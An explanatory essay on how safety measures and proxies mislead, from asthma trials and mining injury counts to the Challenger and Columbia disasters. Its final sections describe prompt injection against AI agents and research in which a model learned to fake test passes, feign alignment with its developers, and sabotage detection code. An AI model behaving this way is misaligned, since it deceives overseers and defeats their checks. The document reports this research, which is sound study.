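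Non-randomised studies had found no such danger. Nelson and colleagues cite one that matched 532 patients who had died of asthma with similar patients who had not, and found almost no association between these deaths and recent salmeterol use. Either this method missed a small increase, perhaps because of differences between the patients, or the excess deaths in SMART were partly due to chance.

### Later trials with inhaled steroids

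The US regulator then required manufacturers to test the drugs in combination with inhaled steroids. Busse, Bateman and colleagues (2018) pooled four trials in which 36,010 patients took either a steroid alone or a steroid with a long-acting beta agonist for 26 weeks. The combination reduced the share of patients who had an asthma attack from 11.7% to 9.8%. Asthma led to hospital admission, intubation or death in 119 patients on the combination and 108 on the steroid alone. These results are consistent with anything from a 17% fall to a 43% rise in the risk of such serious events, so the improvement in ordinary attacks may not have extended to them.

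Two patients on the combination died of asthma, and none on the steroid alone did. The combination group would have had about 16 asthma deaths at the rate seen in SMART's salmeterol group. This suggests that the combination is much safer than doctors might have feared from SMART alone. However, the later trials excluded patients with a history of life-threatening asthma, which explains some of the difference.

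The FDA (2017) removed its most prominent warning from the combined medicines but kept it for long-acting beta agonists sold alone. It said the trials could rule out a doubling of serious events in adults and adolescents, but were not designed to show that there was no increase at all. Busse and colleagues doubt that trials of this kind will ever measure the risk of death or intubation precisely. CAST could measure the risk of death precisely with 1,498 patients only because so many of them died.

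### A surrogate that works

Like extra heartbeats, high blood pressure often causes no symptoms but predicts early death. Randomised trials have found that lowering it with drugs reduces strokes and deaths. Several kinds of drug that lower blood pressure in different ways have this effect, so the benefit is unlikely to come only from another effect of one drug. By contrast, CAST and CAST-II tested three drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, and none of them improved survival.

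## Injury rates and industrial disasters

Safety managers have long treated minor injuries as a warning sign and expected that reducing them would also reduce serious harm. If they are right, a company that lowers its injury count also makes a disaster less likely. Workplace data are well suited to testing this because many countries count deaths separately from lesser injuries.

### The accident triangle

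In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, concluded from about 50,000 incidents that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. He drew these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, separate two claims that grew out of his work: that severe and mild accidents occur in a regular proportion, and that they have similar causes. Preventing minor accidents would help prevent major ones only if they share causes. Nobody can recheck Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are not available.

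National trends give the triangle limited support. The safety consultant Manuele reports that the US workplace death rate fell from 17.0 per 100,000 employees in 1971 to 4.0 in 2005, but only to 3.5 by 2011. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, by Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, reports that non-fatal injuries in construction have declined for decades while deaths have been much harder to reduce. This suggests that fatal and non-fatal injuries have at least partly separate causes. But deaths levelled off rather than rising, so the trend is not evidence that firms exchanged minor injuries for fatal ones.

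### A test on American mines

Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on incident reports that US mines must file with their regulator. They followed 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 and asked whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there the next. Each figure below is the factor by which one more incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

| One more incident of this kind | Before adjustment | Adjusted for hours worked and other incidents |
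|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The first column fits Heinrich's view, but a large mine has more accidents of every kind because more people work there. After adjustment, the two most common kinds of injury no longer predicted deaths. Working time lost to injuries predicted them better. Among mines with the same hours, those that lost more than 100 days to injuries in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days had about the same odds as mines that lost none.

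A count made up mostly of minor injuries is therefore a poor guide to deaths, but these results do not show that more injuries go with fewer deaths. Ten more lost-time injuries could go with between a 10% fall and a 22% rise in the odds of a death. The study also compares mines that happened to have more or fewer injuries, and does not examine what happens when managers are under pressure to lower the count.

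*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the causes of accidents at the same mines, which help explain the weak link. Handling materials and using hand tools caused 56% of the injuries that needed medical treatment but no time off or restricted duty. Neither was among the ten most common causes of death, and together they caused at most 3% of deaths. Powered haulage, which includes vehicles and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths but only 6% of those injuries. A mine could halve its minor injuries with better gloves and lifting equipment and leave its miners almost as likely to die as before. Roof falls made up 73% of the events without injury and 9% of deaths, which may be why those events still had some power to predict deaths.

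A former safety director at General Motors noticed the same mismatch in the late 1980s. He recalls in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains, and that senior managers' faith in the triangle was "a huge barrier" to convincing them of this.

Bayona and colleagues studied 31 utility and construction organisations and found evidence closer to Heinrich's view. Trained observers visited working sites and recorded how many high-energy hazards, such as suspended loads and falls from height, had a safeguard that would still work if someone made a mistake. Firms with lower past injury rates controlled more of these hazards, and firms that controlled more of them had fewer serious injuries and deaths over long periods. This does not prove that lowering the injury rate improves control of the worst hazards, because a well-run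 firm may do everything better. But a general exchange of small failures for large ones would produce the opposite pattern.

### Studies that find the reverse

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, examined Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. In construction, fatal accidents tended to rise when non-fatal accidents fell, and the relationship was statistically significant. Saloniemi and Oksanen thought this supported the view that the two have different causes.

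However, the death rate in construction also rose when there was less building, so an economic slump might have affected both the fatal and non-fatal rates. For example, workers who fear for their jobs may be slower to report a minor injury. Saloniemi and Oksanen warn that non-fatal statistics depend partly on social conditions. The inverse relationship between the two rates also hasn't been a lasting pattern in Finland. The Confederation of Finnish Construction Industries, a trade body, reports that serious accidents are among those that have decreased most, along with falls and injuries to fingers and eyes.

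Mendeloff and Gray (2020), in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, found a similar pattern in construction across 24 US states between 1996 and 2014. States with lower reported injury rates tended to have higher death rates (correlation −0.37). Employers in Georgia reported half as many injuries per worker as those in Wisconsin, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times as high. Mendeloff and Gray excluded road crashes, public transport accidents and violence, which cause many of the deaths but few of the non-fatal injuries. They add that if fatal and non-fatal injuries merely had different causes, the correlation should be near zero rather than negative. But by a standard test on 24 states, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time.

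*Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), by Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, compares major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. Airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a lower death risk, defined as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. The relationship was stronger for more severe events, with a correlation of −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents.

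Chance could explain these correlations. The long-established national airlines had only 15 accidents that killed passengers in 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. Barnett and Wang conclude that chance could plausibly account for the differences between these airlines. If the death rates are mostly due to chance, their correlation with any other figure is about as likely to be negative as positive.

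*UK construction safety* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) comes closest to testing the effect of a target, because it compares large British building firms with and without "zero accident" policies. *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (Neucom, 2020), a critical review by a firm of accident investigators, gives Sherratt and Dainty's counts for four years from 2011.

| | Nine firms with a zero policy | Eleven firms without one |
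|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty describe this as a slight increase and urge caution. The counts imply that the firms with zero policies did about 58% of the work, measured by turnover. If the risk of death per pound of turnover were the same at every firm, there would be about a one in nine chance of all four deaths happening at those firms.

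Neucom objects that Sherratt and Dainty classified the firms from their websites and did not know the conditions on site. By its account, three of the four deaths occurred at one company, Laing O'Rourke, whose board had adopted a zero policy that may not have reached many of its sites. Moving that company to the other group would leave one death among the firms with zero policies and three among those without. Neucom supports zero targets, so it is not a neutral critic, but its example shows how much the result depends on how a single firm is classified. The comparison also covers only deaths and major injuries, so it cannot show whether firms with zero policies had fewer minor injuries but more serious ones.

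### Why counts of deaths settle so little

Deaths are too rare at most firms to show whether a policy has made them more likely. Harvey, Waterson and Dainty give a US construction death rate of 10.1 per 100,000 workers a year in *Beyond ConCA*. At that rate, a building firm with 500 workers would expect one death in about 20 years. If a new policy doubled the risk, the firm would have a 60% chance of going five years without a death, compared with 78% before. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, five years without a death would rule out only death rates above about 12 times the industry average. Even in Yorio and Moore's large sample, only 574 of the 27,446 mines had any year with a death, and 505 of those had just one.

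Companies often use the recordable injury rate instead, which counts most injuries that need more than first aid. In the United States, it is the number of these injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. Bayona and colleagues note that this rate becomes stable only after millions of hours of work, and sometimes hundreds of millions.

Suppose the firm with 500 workers has a true rate of 1, so it expects five recordable injuries a year. By chance alone, it will record three or fewer, a rate of 0.6 or lower, in about one year in four. A manager with a bonus for cutting the rate by 40% would often collect it without changing anything. *The validity of the TR safety observation method on building construction* (1999) found that building sites with the worst observed safety had three times the accident rate of those with the best. Sites had to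 be grouped to find this, because the accident rates of single sites varied so much by chance.

### When reporting an injury costs money

A bonus can also lower the injury count without preventing any injuries. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 earns $200 for every month without a reported injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the crew $4,000, so colleagues may press the worker to keep quiet. A crushed hand needs hospital treatment and a death is hard to hide, so the bonus mostly conceals minor injuries. Bayona and colleagues cite several studies that found injury counts especially prone to under-reporting when firms tie them to incentives.

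Mendeloff and Gray think under-reporting also explains the pattern across states. Reported injury rates are 30% to 40% lower in states where injured workers must wait seven days for compensation than in states where they wait three. Like a bonus, a waiting period makes it less worthwhile to report an injury or take time off. Mendeloff and Gray also suspect that employers who discourage reports are often less committed to safety.

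Differences in reporting could produce an inverse relationship between recorded injuries and deaths, even if no firm has exchanged small accidents for large ones. Suppose a careful firm has 30 injuries and its workers report 90% of them, or 27. A careless firm of the same size has 50, but its workers report only 40%, or 20. The careless firm has the better record and probably the greater risk of a death. Lawmakers can be misled in the same way. In 1999, opponents of a proposed US law on workplace safety programmes pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already had such laws and had above-average rates of lost-workday injuries. However, death rates in all three states were well below average.

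Under-reporting can add to the danger by depriving managers of warnings. Neucom quotes John Green of Laing O'Rourke as saying the projects where workers died had been "performing well on safety". Yet workers at a factory the company owned had raised concerns before concrete panels fell and killed a colleague. An inspector said the companies involved could easily have prevented his death by acting on earlier warnings. A good safety record gave senior managers little reason to look for such concerns, though nobody has shown that a bonus kept the concerns from them.

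### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Even an accurately reported injury rate mostly measures personal safety, the protection of workers from everyday hazards such as slips, cuts and falls. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control, for example by preventing flammable liquid from escaping at a refinery. A broken alarm injures nobody until it contributes to an explosion, so a site can have few injuries and poor process safety for years.

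On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. Liquid poured out of a stack that was open to the air and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Operators had often overfilled the tower during earlier start-ups, and had gradually come to accept this departure from the safety standard because it had done no harm, a pattern known as normalisation of deviance. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of process safety. A separate panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at its American refineries.

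Five years later, BP was using Deepwater Horizon, a rig hired from the drilling company Transocean, and its crew was closing off an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew misread a pressure test and concluded that the well was sealed. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas rose to the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history. Managers from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

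Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its injury statistics, and it paid its executives part of their safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. The statistics could look good because a recordable injury rate counts a death the same as a cut hand, as Bayona and colleagues point out. Eleven deaths therefore add only 11 to the injury count for a whole company.

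Neither case shows that preventing injuries took effort away from process safety, as it did in the earlier budget example. The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting at Texas City, which could have weakened process safety even if nobody had counted injuries. The low injury rate more likely contributed by reassuring managers that the cuts were safe, which would be relaxation rather than trade. Investigators studied these sites because they had exploded, so the two cases cannot show that a low injury rate makes an explosion more likely.

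### Airlines and the reporting of near misses

Commercial aviation is evidence that removing everyday failures does not generally lead to disasters later. Flying has become roughly twice as safe each decade since the 1960s, according to MIT News. Fortune (2025) cites research by Barnett and a colleague that puts the risk of death at 1 in 13.7 million passenger boardings between 2018 and 2022. These figures count deaths, so severe failures became rarer too.

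Large crashes still account for most airline deaths. Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* cites a count of 420 deaths in 2025, more than half of them in a single Air India crash. But accident figures over ten years have stayed close to their best level ever.

Airlines look for problems before anyone gets hurt. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an international standard requires every operator to search safety reports and recorded flight data for weaknesses. American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A work crew that earns a bonus for low injury rates has an incentive not to report. Airlines also share safety data with one another, and Higgins (2025) argues in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on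 safety* that AI companies should do the same.

The contribution of this reporting is hard to measure, because aircraft, cockpit warning systems and pilot training improved over the same decades. The mining study offers some indirect support, since events without injury predicted deaths even after adjustment. Moore and colleagues see this as a reason to keep reporting and investigating near misses.

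Reports can become more frequent while danger falls. Barnett and Wang note that reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' risk of death fell by two thirds. Part of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to report. Penalising airlines for each report would have discouraged reporting while the airlines were becoming safer.

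## How people relax safeguards after a clean record

Near misses prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. Before NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, engineers had found heat damage to booster seals after 14 of the 24 earlier flights. All 24 crews came home safely, and NASA and its contractor gradually came to treat the damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern normalisation of deviance. Her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* popularised the concept, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The same pattern occurred at the Texas City refinery.

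### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, each built from stacked steel segments. Every joint between segments had a main rubber O-ring and a backup behind it. Putty in front of the rings was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. If gas got past both rings, it could burn through the case and destroy the vehicle.

*An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the problem to a 1977 pressure test in which the joint opened slightly under load instead of closing as its designers had expected. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not expect the movement to cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same.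 The table lists some of the damage that followed.

| Flight | Damage found afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Main ring between two segments eroded by 53 thousandths of an inch | No discussion at headquarters' review of the next flight |
| February 1984 | Main rings eroded in two joints | Acceptable, because the worst erosion expected was 90 thousandths and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 95 missing |
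| January 1985 | Hot gas got past the main rings in two segment joints and heated a backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | Main ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 171 thousandths; its backup lost 32 | A formal constraint on launches, which the project manager waived for every later flight |
| October 1985 | Hot gas got past the main rings in two segment joints | No discussion at headquarters' review of the next flight |

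Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to touch the rings. By 1984 NASA accepted some erosion of the main ring. By early 1985 it also accepted gas getting past that ring, on the grounds that the backup would hold, even though it had formally recognised in December 1982 that the backup might not seal once the joint had opened. In April 1985 the damage was almost twice the supposed maximum, but officials blamed a faulty leak test and kept flying. Each time, they compared new damage with what earlier flights had survived. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

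Visible failures became more common in this case. Seal damage occurred on 2 of the first 9 flights and on 9 of the last 10 before the Challenger disaster. But the mission record stayed clean, which reassured people about the damage.

### A leak test, a list of open problems and a missing comparison

NASA's checks added to the danger. Before each flight, technicians tested the rings by pumping air into the space between them. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in, and a joint might pass even if its main ring did not seal. So NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and later to 200. But the higher pressure made holes in the putty that could let jets of hot gas reach the rings in flight. The share of flights with damage to nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Commission they had known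 the test could cause such holes. They kept the test because passing at high pressure showed that a joint's main ring could seal.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close its outstanding problems, particularly those open for six months or more. A Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, proposed closing the O-ring problem even though his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, so nobody raised the launch constraint at the review. The project manager called the entry an error. He had waived the constraint for every flight since July, so a correct entry might not have changed the decision.

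The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the rings. In their own tests, a ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with a metal surface that was moving away from it. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

Before Challenger's launch, managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at anything from 53°F to 75°F. They left out the flights without damage. Rings in the joints between segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The joint temperature at Challenger's launch was 31°F.

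### Success as evidence of safety

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised NASA for treating each successful flight as proof that the damage was harmless. Officials had noted that the erosion in January 1985 reached only a third of the ring's radius, while in an experiment a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The design has failed even though the bridge still stands, because a safety factor is meant to prevent any cracking. If engineers don't understand why the erosion varies from flight to flight, they can't be confident that it won't be three times as deep next time.

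According to Feynman, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. But even if the engineers were right, the shuttle had a 79% chance of flying 24 times without a loss, so its record could not show who was right.

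Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule seems to have been that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the period NASA wanted to certify. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts. It then dropped the doubling for one set of turbine blades and set their limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Finally, some people argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, although the Federal Aviation Administration counted any crack. By that definition, Feynman wrote, no engine had yet failed.

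### Warnings in plain view

At NASA, engineers recorded the booster damage, analysed it and presented it at formal reviews, so the failures weren't concealed from the people who could act. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, says everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history, and asks how they came to judge it safe. One reason was that the signals were mixed. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the fault. Some damage seemed to come from circumstances too unusual to recur. Once erosion became frequent, its regularity suggested that the boosters were working as predicted.

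Senior officials saw less of the evidence than the engineers did. In an 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage, Thiokol concluded that cold had made gas more likely to get past the rings. The headquarters review received a single page that didn't mention temperature. NASA's chief engineer later said he would have insisted on a new design if he had known in 1982 that the backup ring was unreliable. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's layers obscured the seriousness of the problem without anyone needing to hide it. But fuller information didn't stop the flights. In August 1985 headquarters received a detailed history of the erosion and was advised in the same briefing that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission later considered that history sufficient to require a repair before the next launch.

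An employer who suspects that workers are hiding injuries can stop paying bonuses for low counts and protect those who report. NASA already had the reports, so it needed instead a limit on acceptable damage that project managers could not change after each flight, and someone outside the project with the power to halt launches. The Commission therefore recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency.

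### Columbia and the foam strikes

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam may have come off on every mission. On 10% of the flights with visible evidence, it came from the same part of the tank as the piece that hit Columbia. The Board described a "pattern of acceptance", in which NASA tolerated the foam problem without sufficient engineering justification. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a similar piece of foam and discounted foam as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

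NASA had made many of the changes recommended after Challenger, but Vaughan reports that its new safety office never received the direct authority the Commission wanted. Safety staff at each NASA centre still answered to that centre's director and were funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA lost other improvements over time, partly because of budget decisions by Congress and the White House.

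### Hindsight and missing comparisons

An investigator who knows which part failed can easily pick out the warnings about it. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports that the Commission considered Challenger a predictable accident. Vaughan replies that every shuttle mission had anomalies in many parts, so neither the erosion nor the foam stood out as it does now. But hindsight only partly explains why Challenger looks predictable. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote that if the failure of April 1985 were repeated in a segment joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. He warned that the result could be loss of life.

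A harder objection is that organisations accept many deviations that never cause a disaster. NASA accepted cracks in the shuttle's turbine blades, for example, and all three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. It may also have accepted foam loss more than a hundred times before foam destroyed Columbia on the programme's 113th mission. NASA refused to accept some other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct that it halted flights to repair. To measure how much normalisation adds to risk, researchers would need to count accepted deviations, including the harmless ones, and compare them with faults that NASA fixed promptly.

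The Columbia findings are not an independent test of Vaughan's theory either. She worked for the Board as a researcher and writer, and its staff compared their evidence with her account of Challenger. The parallels may well be real, but investigators who already knew the theory were more likely to notice them.

Accounts also differ on what the managers believed. The Commission concluded that they accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", and Feynman compared their decisions to Russian roulette. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's reply that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe. The calculations and reviews support her view, since people who know they are gambling have less reason to produce them. But Robert Ebeling, who managed Thiokol's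 work on the ignition system, was not convinced. He began a memo in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" and later testified that he had wanted to stop shipping motors until the company fixed the seals, but had not said so "to the right people". The threat of punishment might deter managers from knowingly gambling, but it would do little if they sincerely believed the boosters were safe.

### When automation rarely fails

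People can also relax without deciding to accept a risk. If a machine nearly always works, its supervisors may watch it less closely and lose the skill to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine parts of a job and rely on a human operator to step in when something goes wrong. The operator must then handle the hardest situations with less recent practice than someone who does the whole job by hand.

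*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) reports that flight trainers had noticed some loss of manual skill in airline pilots who relied heavily on automatic systems. One training manager said that even good co-pilots became inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on a highly automated aircraft. His airline doubled part of the training they received before commanding an older model. But Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had attributed to lost flying skill, and many pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to keep in practice.

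Inattention had already contributed to crashes. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami left the autopilot flying while they tried to fix an indicator light. They didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending, even though an altitude alert sounded, and they flew into the ground.

One of Earl Wiener's half-serious laws, reprinted after his death in Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws* (2013), is that "digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors." For example, Wiener and Curry describe a crew in the southern hemisphere who entered their starting latitude into a navigation computer as north instead of south. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the mistake until after take-off, and the aircraft had to turn back. A pilot steering by hand might often drift slightly off course, but would be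 unlikely to mistake one hemisphere for the other.

A device meant to prevent a serious error can also cause it. On some propeller aircraft, if an engine loses power during take-off, an automatic system reduces drag by turning that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. The system is meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. On one flight from Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered it on the right engine, which had not lost power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was still driving the aircraft, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific.

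These cases show that automation can cause large errors, but not that it makes them more common or more severe overall. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, reports an experiment that did not support his hypothesis. Crews flew a simulator session in either the DC-9-30, which has a traditional cockpit, or the related MD-88, which has a computerised one. Two independent analyses found no statistically significant difference in the severity of the two groups' errors. The experiment did not test whether crews became less attentive over months of trouble-free flying, and a single session gives little opportunity to observe rare errors.

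Some automation has made flying safer. Wiener and Curry attribute a dramatic fall in crashes into the ground after 1974 to systems that warn pilots when they are too close to it, even though these systems often gave false alarms. Passengers' risk of death has continued to fall as cockpits have become more automated.

A more reliable machine improves safety only if its supervisors don't relax too much. Suppose an automatic system makes 10 dangerous errors in every 10,000 flights and the crew catches 90% of them, leaving 1 uncaught. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes only 2. If the crew still catches 90%, uncaught errors drop to 0.2. If their attention slips and they catch half, 1 error gets through, as before. If they catch only 30%, 1.4 get through, so the flights are more dangerous even though the system makes 80% fewer errors.

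### Extending the idea to AI agents

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The essay concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or web page, hoping the system will follow them. An AI agent that can send messages or run commands might then leak private data or delete files. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the essay because he had long wondered whether anyone would take the danger seriously without a prominent case of real economic harm. In his summary, organisations that get away with ignoring safety rules make the habit part of their culture, which works until something goes wrong.

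Suppose a coding agent asks a developer's permission before every command. After approving 500 harmless commands, the developer switches the requests off. If 1 command in 2,000 would destroy something valuable, there was a 78% chance that none of the first 500 would. If the agent runs 200 commands a day, it will then destroy something valuable about once every ten days, with nobody checking its commands. The developer may also have stopped reading the requests carefully long before switching them off, as a pilot may stop watching a reliable autopilot.

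The case for applying normalisation of deviance to AI rests mainly on the analogy with NASA. Willison started from the observation that prompt injection had not yet caused any headline-making harm, and he was writing before the AI incidents of 2026. Users who supervise an agent less are not necessarily normalising deviance, because they may reasonably give it more freedom once it has become more reliable. To test for normalisation, researchers would need to follow the same users over time, record which permissions they granted, and measure whether they loosened their controls faster than the agent's failure rate fell.

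In some ways, people who use AI agents have less evidence of risk than NASA did. After most flights, engineers could take the boosters apart and measure how much of each O-ring had burned away. An agent that ignores a malicious instruction, or never receives one, may leave no comparable sign of how close it came to failing. Past success is also weaker evidence of safety when the threat is an attacker rather than heat or cold, since an attacker can wait until the agent has access to something worth stealing.

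## Experiments in training AI models against a check

AI developers can copy a system, train one copy against a check, and test both copies as often as their budget allows, which NASA could not do with its shuttles. Comparing the copies can show whether the training removed a failure, moved it to cases the check does not cover, or made it rarer but worse.

### Over-optimising a reward model

The best-known early experiment studied reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. Collecting enough human ratings to see where a reward model goes wrong is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the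 gold model's scores.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

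where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The divergence itself is about ln(n) − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks when the system picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 24 million would be no better than taking an answer at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

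Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but penalising KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their settings.

Later work suggests that such declines are common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on faulty rewards in many small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell once optimisation passed some point. Their analysis suggests that a decline is less likely when the faulty reward closely resembles the true one and more likely under stronger optimisation.

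A score can also rise while the quality of the work stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which revising an AI's instructions raised an automated judge's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised instructions used the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

These experiments measured average quality, so they cannot show whether failures became rarer and more severe.

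### Safety training that worked on chat tests

In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic researchers, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tasks, for example by giving it documents describing the tricks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, where such cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program exit early with a success signal, so that its tests appeared to pass.

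The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals while pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers gave it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage it about 12% of the time.

The team then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards good replies to chat-style prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment fell to zero on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task with tools.

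Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of chats and 10% of agentic tasks, and safety training lowers these rates to 0% and 7% respectively. If 95% of the tests are chats, the recorded failure rate drops from 10% to 0.35%, a 29-fold improvement. But the failure rate in agentic tasks has fallen by less than a third, and an agent can do damage without a person acting on its advice.

The study is therefore evidence of concealment and of some real repair. Even on the agentic tests where most of the misalignment survived, about 30% was gone, and these figures give no sign that safety training made agentic behaviour worse. The team found that more varied safety training worked better. So did inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so that it does not learn to associate cheating with malice. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation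 prompting cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove misalignment or leave it to appear only when a cue is present. Earlier work had found that models trained to write insecure computer code also give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on unrelated subjects. Building on this, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, sometimes with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

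| Model and share of insecure code in its training data | Ordinary questions | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
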